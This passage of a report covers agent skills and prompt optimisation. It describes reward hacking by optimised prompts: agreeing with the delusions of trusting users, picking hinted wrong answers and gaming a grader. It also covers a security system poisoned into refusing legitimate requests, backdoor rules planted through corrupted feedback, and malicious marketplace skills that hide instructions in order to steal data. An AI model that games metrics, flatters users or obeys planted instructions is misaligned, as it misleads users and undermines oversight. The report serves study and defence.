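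In one task, the agent had to use American river records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents succeeded in 1.9 per cent of runs, and they often failed because they used a simple threshold or the wrong statistical distribution. With a skill that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and showed how to compute it, success rose to 68.5 per cent. The gain shows that these details helped, but not that putting them in a separate skill did, since a flat prompt could have included them.

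The average gain is also close to a best case. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also chose good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

Concise skills did better than exhaustive ones. Tasks gained 19.0 points with short skills, 21.5 with standard-length skills, 14.5 with detailed skills and 0.7 with the longest. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. But each group contains different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest skills. A better test would compare a short and a long skill on the same task.

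The skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest fall was 7.4 percentage points, or four of 54 runs, so chance may explain some of these cases. In others, the skill prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach or led the agent to use software it couldn't debug.

Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of SkillsBench in which such skills lowered the success rate by 1.3 points on average. In the latest version, they lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points for the three combinations tested. Bad advice was only part of the problem, because in 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with the agents Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill. Unlike the optimisers in the previous section, these agents also wrote their skills without practising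 the task and checking the score.

### The same text, loaded in different ways

A fair test of splitting has to give the agent access to the same text either way. Nakasuji (2026), in *Skill Blocks*, did this on five benchmarks, using a service that reported its model as GPT-5.5. Nakasuji divided each skill into sections and compared four ways of loading them:

- The prompt contains the whole skill from the start.
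- The prompt contains a short core, and the model calls a tool to load other sections.
- The prompt contains the core and a catalogue, and the model picks a section before it goes on.
- The prompt contains the core and short summaries, and the model fetches more detail only if it needs it.

To allow for prompt caching, Nakasuji counted a cached token as a tenth of a new one on the three multi-turn benchmarks. This can change how the methods rank on token use. On SynthProc, an artificial benchmark with a library of 45 operations, the catalogue method used more raw tokens than the whole skill (70,528 against 65,380) but 14.8 per cent fewer after the adjustment.

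The three middle columns show the change in input tokens compared with loading the whole skill.

| Benchmark | Skill length, in tokens | Tool | Catalogue | Summaries | Success, whole skill | Success, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (trivia) | 1,966 | +48.4% | +10.4% | −27.4% | 84.1% | 84.1–84.9% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 8,116 | −35.6% | −31.7% | −39.8% | 80.0% | 80.7–81.1% |
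| ALFWorld (household tasks, multi-turn) | 1,087 | −12.6% | +24.2% | −3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments, multi-turn) | 6,097 | −62.5% | −23.0% | −52.8% | 67.9% | 59.5–73.8% |
| SynthProc (multi-turn) | 9,728 | −73.0% | −14.8% | −66.6% | 100% | 100% |

Loading on demand saved most when the skill was long and the task needed little of it. A ScienceWorld task generally needs one of 16 procedures. The ALFWorld skill is short and its procedures are always needed, so there was little to leave out. On SearchQA, the prompt strongly encouraged loading sections before answering, and the model loaded about two per question.

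Nakasuji gives a formula for the trade-off when there is no caching:

saving ≈ Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)sᵢ − [ (r − 1)(F + c + X) + rT ]

Here sᵢ is the length of optional section i and pᵢ is the chance that a task needs it, so the sum is the average amount of text left out. The part in square brackets is the extra text the model processes because of loading. It depends on r, the number of model calls, and on the lengths of the fixed instructions (F), the skill's core (c), the task itself (X) and the description of the loading tool (T).

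Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections puts its theft and water-damage branches in separate sections of 3,000 tokens each. Each claim needs only one of them, so splitting leaves out 3,000 tokens. Suppose also that the fixed instructions, the core and the claim total 4,000 tokens, and the tool's description takes 200. If loading a branch takes one extra call, that call repeats the 4,000 tokens, and both calls include the description. Splitting then adds 4,000 + 2 × 200 = 4,400 tokens, which is 1,400 more than it leaves out. If repeated tokens count as a tenth, splitting adds only about 620 and saves about 2,380 overall.

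An insurer with steady traffic could go further and keep the entire procedure in the cache between claims. It would then be cheap to include, while a branch loaded partway through a claim would be new text every time. Nakasuji's single-turn figures exclude this caching, so they may overstate what a busy service would save by splitting the procedure.

Nakasuji found no significant difference in success on any of the benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, the agent completed 57 of 84 tasks with the whole skill, 62 with the tool and 50 with the catalogue. When Nakasuji repeated ScienceWorld with the service set to GPT-5.6, the agent completed 52 of 90 tasks with the whole skill and 58 to 60 with the other methods, a difference that could be due to chance. The tests could have missed small effects, but the results give no clear sign that a strong model works better when unneeded sections are left out of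 its prompt. The large harm from irrelevant policy text in Luo and colleagues' experiments occurred with inexpensive models.

Deleting text can also be better than loading it on demand. A separate version of the SpreadsheetBench skill permanently left out six sections. It used 55.5 per cent fewer tokens than the whole skill and passed 81.1 per cent of the tests. The risk is that a rare request will need one of the deleted sections.

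### One document or a grouped library?

Nakasuji started with finished skills. A related question is whether an agent that learns from a series of tasks should store its lessons in one document, a pool of separate entries, or a library with one skill for each kind of procedure.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGLoW*, built such a grouped library in four steps:

1. The agent attempts each task several times. A model compares the attempts and writes notes on what helped.
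2. An algorithm groups the tasks, giving most weight to how the agent solved them and less to their subject.
3. A model condenses each group's notes into one skill, keeping the conditions for using it, the main steps and common mistakes, and removing details that apply to only one task.
4. The new library replaces the old one only if its score in real runs is no more than 0.02 below the best so far, on a scale from 0 to 1.

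For each task, the agent receives a general skill and, if one is similar enough, the skill for the closest group. Yan and colleagues tested this with three models on terminal work, software repair, ALFWorld and research-level maths, using 20 to 53 tasks from each. These are the averages over the 12 combinations:

| What the agent receives | Success rate | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 37.1% | – |
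| One document, condensed in a single pass | 39.1% | 2.0 |
| Entries retrieved from a flat pool | 42.1% | 5.0 |
| One document, optimised with SkillOpt | 49.6% | 12.5 |
| Grouped library | 54.3% | 17.2 |

SkillOpt is the fairest comparison because it also had several rounds to improve its text. The grouped library scored seven to eight points higher than SkillOpt on terminal work, software repair and maths. On ALFWorld, where all tasks use the same small set of actions, SkillOpt's single document did better with two models and tied with the third. Grouping therefore seems most useful when the tasks require different procedures.

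The test put the flat pool at a disadvantage. The pool learned from only one round of attempts, and its retrieved entries went into a single file used for every task, so the agent never got entries chosen for its own task. After one round, the grouped library had gained 11.2 points, still more than twice the pool's gain but slightly less than SkillOpt's final result.

These scores come from the same tasks that supplied the lessons, and each combination ran once. On 60 new ALFWorld tasks, average success rose from 73.9 per cent without skills to 83.9 per cent with the grouped library. Yan and colleagues made no other comparison on those tasks, so the library's advantage over a single document remains untested on new tasks.

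The library was easier to store because the notes on individual tasks had 3.6 times as many words. Its quality depended on how the tasks were grouped. One group combined eight terminal tasks as different as running a debugger and recovering a damaged log. The skill for that group fixed one task and broke another.

### Reading a procedure or delegating it

An agent can also hand a skill to a subagent, a second run of a model with its own context. The subagent receives the skill and a description of the job, does the work and returns only the result, so the main agent doesn't have to read the skill or the subagent's intermediate steps.

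*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that read skills themselves with agents that delegated them to subagents, using 64 SkillsBench tasks. With the original skills, reading worked as well as or better than delegating for every model tested. With a new set of skills, delegating worked better, and the smaller models gained most.

The new skills were step-by-step procedures with defined inputs and outputs. For example, a security audit skill takes the location of a scan report, a severity filter and a list of columns, and returns a list of records with named fields. A main agent can use such a description to decide what to hand over. Most of the original skills contained relevant knowledge but did not define their inputs and outputs.

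Piriyakulkij and colleagues changed the skills' content as well as adding contracts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts. A model had written the new skills from successful runs on the same tasks. Both approaches used these skills, so the comparison is fair, but an insurer would rarely have skills so closely matched to its next claim.

On more than 80 per cent of tasks, delegation with the stronger models reduced the longest context that any one model had to handle. But it used substantially more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information for each subagent. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues added irrelevant skills to the list, accuracy fell less with delegation than with reading.

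### Skills that the agent never opens

A flat prompt puts every instruction in the model's context, but a separate skill helps only if the agent finds, opens and follows it. In April 2026, Liu, Ji and colleagues tested this on 84 SkillsBench tasks in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, making conditions more realistic one step at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Situation | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
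|---|---|---|
| Agent has to load the right skills | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Agent has the right skills and chooses what to load | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Same, with distracting skills added | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Agent searches about 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the same collection without the right ones | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

When Claude could choose which skills to open, it opened all the right ones in only 49 per cent of runs, and in 31 per cent once there were distractors. When it had to search for skills and none were tailored to the task, it lost most of its gain, and Qwen and a third model, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly lower than they did with no skills.

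An agent can open a skill and still fail the task. When given the choice, Kimi opened at least one skill in 86 per cent of runs, against 62 per cent for Claude, but making Kimi load every skill didn't improve its score. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues concluded that agents usually open the skills supplied but often fail afterwards. The agent program probably matters, since it determines how skills appear to the model.

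Finding the right skills was difficult even for a capable agent. The best method, which let Claude try several queries and inspect the results, put 65.5 per cent of the right skills among its first five choices, compared with 26.6 per cent for keyword search alone. Liu and colleagues then let Claude attempt each task once and rewrite the skills it had found into a set for that task. This raised Claude's score from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent when the right skills were in the collection, but didn't help when they were missing.

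### Similar descriptions and larger libraries

If two skills have similar descriptions, the agent may choose the wrong one. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in June in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, using an office chat assistant at Microsoft that had nine skills. The assistant confused the skill for finding people with the skill for looking up a person's manager when their descriptions overlapped.

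Selection was measured on 372 synthetic requests using F1, which penalises both wrong and missed selections. Descriptions that staff had tuned by hand scored 79.4 per cent. A model's first drafts averaged 78.4 per cent, and one rewrite based on examples of wrong selections raised this to 79.2 per cent. That gain is about the size of the normal variation between runs. The practical benefit was the time saved, as the automated process tuned a description in 3.8 minutes and a member of staff took 120 minutes.

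A larger test used ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools. One rewrite improved F1 by 4.45 points, almost as much as ten rounds of revision (4.65). The number of tools to choose from affected F1 much more than the number of rewrites. With a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools, F1 was about 91 per cent before any optimisation. When a search engine picked 20 candidates from the entire collection, it was about 70 per cent.

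*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, also concluded that searching an ungrouped library can become less reliable as the library grows. Grouping skills under a few headings reduces the number of options at each step. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' tests with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the best results came when the main agent read the headings itself and delegated only the skills beneath them.

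Better wording can't separate skills whose purposes overlap. If a phone disappears on a train, both a theft skill and an accidental-loss skill could apply until the customer explains what happened. Zhou and colleagues found that an optimised description that does well on the training requests but much worse on new ones is a warning sign of such overlap. The developer then has to merge the skills, change what each one covers or add a rule for choosing between them.

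### Conflicts and missing context

Skills can also contradict one another. Suppose the theft skill tells the agent to value a stolen bicycle at the price of a new one, while a shared valuation skill tells it to deduct for wear. An agent that loads both has to guess which rule applies. The smaller gains on SkillsBench tasks with four or more skills may reflect such conflicts, though Li and colleagues didn't measure them separately. A flat prompt can contain contradictions too, but an editor who has the whole text open is more likely to notice them.

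Delegation adds another problem, because a subagent has only the information that the main agent passes on. If the customer mentioned early in the conversation that the bicycle was borrowed, a subagent that receives only a list of stolen items will value it as the customer's own. An input contract helps if it requires the main agent to state who owns each item, but whoever writes the contract has to anticipate that ownership will matter.

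### Dividing up the twelve-step claim

The insurer doesn't have to choose one form for the whole procedure. The evidence points to a division like this:

| Part of the procedure | Where to put it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The list of twelve steps, a one-line summary of each branch and the approval rule | Text that is always present | Every claim needs the overall order, and the agent may have to change branches |
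| Instructions for identifying the customer, recording the loss, classifying the claim, checking for earlier claims and making the offer (steps 1, 3, 4, 8 and 11) | Text that is always present | These steps apply to every claim, so loading them separately would save nothing |
| Steps 5 to 7 for theft, and steps 5 to 7 for water damage | One loadable skill for each branch | A claim needs only one of them |
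| Valuing the loss (step 9) | Text that is always present, or a subagent if it requires a long search for prices | The job has a clear input and output |
| Checking the policy dates, subtracting the customer's share and saving the record (steps 2, 10 and 12) | Code | The rules are exact |
| Blocking offers on losses above £10,000 until a senior handler approves | Code | A model could ignore a written rule |

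Code should also load the branch skill as soon as the model has classified the claim. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude and Qwen both did better when they had to load the right skills than when they could choose. If new evidence shows that a burst pipe, not a burglar, caused the damage, the agent can use the summaries in the main prompt to correct the classification, and code can then load the other branch.

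Splitting may not be worth the effort with only two branches. If each takes a few hundred tokens, the insurer can keep both in the prompt and still use code for the exact rules. Splitting becomes more attractive with 30 types of claim and several pages of instructions for each. Before adopting it, the insurer should run the same claims through the split version and through a single prompt containing the same text, then compare the cost per claim and the share of claims handled correctly from start to finish.

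## Are optimised prompts easier to oversee than trained weights?

Suppose the insurer scores its claims agent on customer satisfaction, and the agent learns to skip the check for forced entry when a customer seems likely to complain. If it learned this through fine-tuning, the habit is stored somewhere in billions of weights, and the insurer can find it only by observing the agent's behaviour. If it learned this through prompt optimisation, the new prompt probably contains a sentence about customers who complain. A manager can read that sentence, delete it, and restore the old prompt if the agent gets worse.

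Prompt optimisers do pick up such habits. GEPA reconstructed much of a grader's rubric in Yang and Li's tests. *PREFPO* (2026) reports that TextGrad gamed the evaluation criteria 86 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the paper's own method.

### Three tasks with a flaw in the reward

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether people can really find such habits by reading the prompt. They built three environments in which a model can score higher by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the metric instead of doing the intended task:

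- In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark by the user or a line of metadata, and the metric rewards the hinted answer. On the other half it rewards the correct one.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about delusional ideas, for example that street lights are watching them. Notes on past conversations show whether the user trusts AI uncritically. The metric rewards agreeing with trusting users and correcting sceptical ones.
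- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases, then has to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader reads this self-criticism, so an answer that admits no faults tends to score higher.

The target model was Qwen3-30B-A3B. GEPA improved its prompt with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 as the optimiser model, and reinforcement learning trained the same target model for comparison. Biddulph and Carroll recorded the measured reward, which includes the flaw, and an intended reward, which doesn't. These are the figures for the prompts with the highest measured reward:

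| Environment | Measured reward | Intended reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (best prompt for each of six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The hacking rate is the share of opportunities in which the model used the exploit. The prompts that produced these figures are blunt. The Targeted Sycophancy prompt, for example, divides users into believers and sceptics and tells the model never to question a believer's views.

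### Reading the prompt or reading the reasoning

Developers who train with reinforcement learning often look for hacking in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. To compare this reasoning with optimised prompts, Biddulph and Carroll took the answers that used the exploit and had GPT-5 judge whether the optimised prompt or, for a trained model, the reasoning described it. Two human annotators checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

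Among models that hacked often, the prompts revealed the exploit more reliably than the trained models' reasoning did in all three environments. The gap was widest in Word Chain, where prompts described the exploit in 93 per cent of cases when the optimiser model was told to look for exploits, compared with 1 per cent for the trained models' reasoning.

In Targeted Sycophancy, the models that hacked most revealed the exploit in their reasoning in 45 per cent of cases. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that this would rise to about 75 per cent with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, which would still be lower than the rate for the prompts. Both figures use a generous definition that counts any stated reason for agreeing other than the truth of the idea. The trained models rarely wrote that they were agreeing because the user was trusting.

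In Hinted MMLU, 603 of the 632 prompts described the exploit. The advantage over reasoning was smaller there, because Qwen tended to mention the hints even before training.

The design favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so the trained models could use them without mentioning them. Complex exploits, such as tricking the tests in a coding task, usually show up in the reasoning. For those, Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be only about as revealing as the reasoning.

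In three of the four versions of the GEPA search, the optimiser model had instructions to find reward hacks, because the models otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest them. The results for Hinted MMLU were almost the same without those instructions. In each of the other two environments, only one ordinary search produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60 per cent. The prompts from the Word Chain search described the exploit in 32 per cent of cases, far below 93 per cent but well above 1 per cent. One search per environment is very little evidence, so the claim that ordinary optimisation produces prompts that state the exploit openly rests mainly on Hinted MMLU.

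### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then had Gemini 3 Pro, as a stand-in for a human editor, remove the instructions that caused hacking. This lowered the measured reward, raised the intended reward and reduced hacking. One cleaned prompt for Hinted MMLU contained only the required answer format. A cleaned prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to correct all users kindly, whether or not they were trusting.

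Gemini had a description of the exploit to remove, which a developer may not have. Biddulph and Carroll therefore repeated the test with only a general definition of reward hacking. In Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, the intended reward and hacking rate were very similar to before. In Word Chain they were not:

| Word Chain prompts | Intended reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA wrote them | 0.392 | 47.0% |
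| Cleaned, with the exploit described | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Cleaned, with a general definition | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The hacking rates have standard errors of 6 to 10 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With the general definition, Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that every user would ask for critique. A person who knows the task would be more likely to spot the problem.

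Knowing about one exploit doesn't help with the others. A cleaned Word Chain prompt still contained advice to link words through "the" or "a", and a claim that a phrase like "the car" would score well, although the users had asked for set phrases such as "fast food". The grader seems too lenient, which is a second flaw, and Gemini had no instructions to remove advice that exploited it.

### Using a prompt to explain a trained model

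In two of the three environments, no prompt matched the measured reward from reinforcement learning. To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll showed the optimiser model the answers and scores of a trained model, the teacher, next to those of the target model. Adding the teacher's answers and scores raised GEPA's final reward by 0.177 in Word Chain. It had no significant effect in the other two environments, but the test in Targeted Sycophancy could easily have missed an effect because it used only nine searches per version. Adding the teacher's reasoning never helped significantly, and it may have made results worse in Word Chain.

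Optimising a prompt to imitate a trained teacher model saves no training if the developer has to train the teacher first, but it can provide a readable account of what the teacher learned. The account may be incomplete, since a prompt can imitate some of the teacher's behaviour and miss the rest. A commenter on Biddulph's post *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained and prompted models to find what the prompt leaves out.

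Length also makes a prompt harder to check. *PREFPO* found that existing optimisers can produce prompts that are 14.7 times as long as the original, or in which 34 per cent of the content is repetition. Biddulph and Carroll shortened finished prompts by having Gemini split them into small pieces and propose five sets of pieces to delete in each of 20 rounds. They scored every shortened version and kept those that no other version beat on both length and reward.

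The best Word Chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its measured reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65. The best Targeted Sycophancy prompt shrank from 3,537 to 1,927, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.76. In every environment, prompts could lose more than half their length, keep at least 95 per cent of their reward and still describe the exploit. The instructions that remain are more likely to be the ones that matter, which helps anyone deciding what to delete.

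### The same words, interpreted by the weights

An optimised prompt contains everything the optimiser changed, but a reader can't fully predict the model's behaviour from it, because the weights determine how the model responds to the text.

If a model already has a bad habit, the optimiser doesn't need to add it to the prompt. In an early version of Word Chain, Qwen rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt, so the optimised prompts didn't mention the exploit. A model may also ignore its prompt. In Hinted MMLU, one kind of hint was an earlier answer by the assistant. GEPA's prompts instructed Qwen to repeat that answer, but the user told it not to anchor on the answer, and Qwen often followed the user's instruction. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted that instruction, the reward from one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

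Some prompts caused hacking without describing it. After cleaning, one prompt still called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which alone made it copy the script's answer more often. Another told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful reader would notice such leftover phrases.

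Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with the score reversed and found a prompt with trivia about honey and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76 to 10 per cent. The search could add trivia but had to keep the prompt consistent with the task. The original prompt worked well with the same instruction about the answer's format, so the damage came from combining that instruction with the trivia. A careful reader might delete the trivia as clutter, but would hardly predict a fall of 66 points.

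A single test run would expose that prompt, and an ordinary search would discard it for its low score. Harmless-looking text that changes something the metric doesn't measure is more worrying, because neither the score nor a reading would reveal it. Reading the prompt therefore doesn't replace testing the model. Fine-tuning leaves the same uncertainty about the original model and adds a change that nobody can read.

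### Poisoned feedback

Optimisers learn from scores, comments and reference answers, and an attacker who can tamper with any of these may be able to influence the prompt. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with TextGrad, using GPT-4.1 as both target and optimiser, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark.

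| What the attacker controls | Harmful compliance at the start | Highest level during the search |
|---|---|---|
| The requests used for optimisation | 7% | 5% |
| The requests, with fake scores written into them | 7% | 30% |
| The same, but only a tenth of the requests | 8% | 18% |
| The score itself | 7% | 54% |

Harmful requests alone did no damage, apparently because the helpfulness score also favoured safe answers. When Zhao and colleagues replaced that score with one for correctness, compliance rose by 18 points without any tampering, so a developer can cause this problem by accident. The last column gives the worst of 50 steps, so the final prompt of a typical search might be less harmful.

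A simple defence is to mark where each user's request begins and ends, so that the optimiser model doesn't treat text inside it as a real score. This cut the rise caused by fake scores from 23 points to 7, with no loss of helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues also suggest comparing several independent metrics and investigating when their results conflict. Reading the prompts would help too, because the worst ones contained explicit instructions to minimise refusals or ignore safety rules.

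A planted rule can be much narrower. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrupted 30 per cent of the reference answers that SkillOpt used for training on SearchQA. Each corrupted question contained a marker, and its reference answer was a phrase the attacker chose. All three searches produced a skill with a rule linking the marker to the phrase. The agent gave the planted answer on all 200 test questions with the marker and on none of the 200 without it. In the one run with a matched comparison, the agent got 169 ordinary questions right, against 171 with a skill trained on clean data, so its score on these questions would not have raised suspicion.

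However, the rule was written in plain English, in a skill of about 600 to 1,600 words. When Koh and colleagues deleted it from one skill, the planted answers stopped and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Attackers can also plant backdoors in weights, but a developer can't remove those by finding and deleting a sentence.

The same attack failed in all three searches on SpreadsheetBench. SkillOpt tells its optimiser model to avoid values specific to one task, and its limit on the number of edits can remove a planted rule that gets past this instruction. Koh and colleagues warn against relying on the instruction or the limit, since neither was designed as a defence.

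SkillOpt accepts or rejects a group of edits together, so a planted rule can pass validation alongside a useful edit. In one test, a useful edit raised the validation score from 0.17 to about 0.37 with or without the planted rule. Koh and colleagues propose testing each edit separately and recording which examples it came from, but they haven't tried these defences. Separate tests would need to be large, because random variation let the planted rule through in three of ten attempts when it was tested alone, even though it had no effect on the average score.

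A system can learn a bad rule from correct feedback. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security system that learns from attacks it has blocked. An attacker can stage a real attack that leads the system to learn too broad a rule. The system then still blocks the attack but also refuses legitimate requests.

### Skills from strangers

People share skills through public marketplaces, and a company that downloads a skill lets somebody else write part of its agent's instructions. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that harmful content can be in a skill's description, its instructions or its scripts. This content can steal passwords and data or install malware.

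Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 public skills and confirmed 400 as malicious, or less than 0.3 per cent. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a warning from the network company Cisco that a single campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly a fifth of that marketplace. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, and according to *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1 per cent of them had at least one vulnerability. This figure doesn't measure malice, because a vulnerability may be only a careless mistake.

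Marketplaces scan skills automatically, but the results are hard to interpret. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the share flagged as suspicious ranges from 6 per cent on one marketplace to 46.8 per cent on another, which suggests many false alarms. Scanners also miss malicious skills. MalSkills found 262 previously unknown ones on three marketplaces that already ran security checks. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR built a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and Nvidia and, by the firm's own account, reached 26,000 agents.

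Human reviewers can also miss hidden instructions. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills and describes in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) how some conceal text from reviewers. The case for readable instructions assumes that the reviewer sees everything the model receives. A company can make sure of this by reviewing the raw files, including scripts, and using only the exact version it reviewed. Code can limit the damage from anything the review misses. For example, if the insurer's claims agent has no tool for sending files outside the company and can't run scripts that do so, a hidden instruction to send them will fail.
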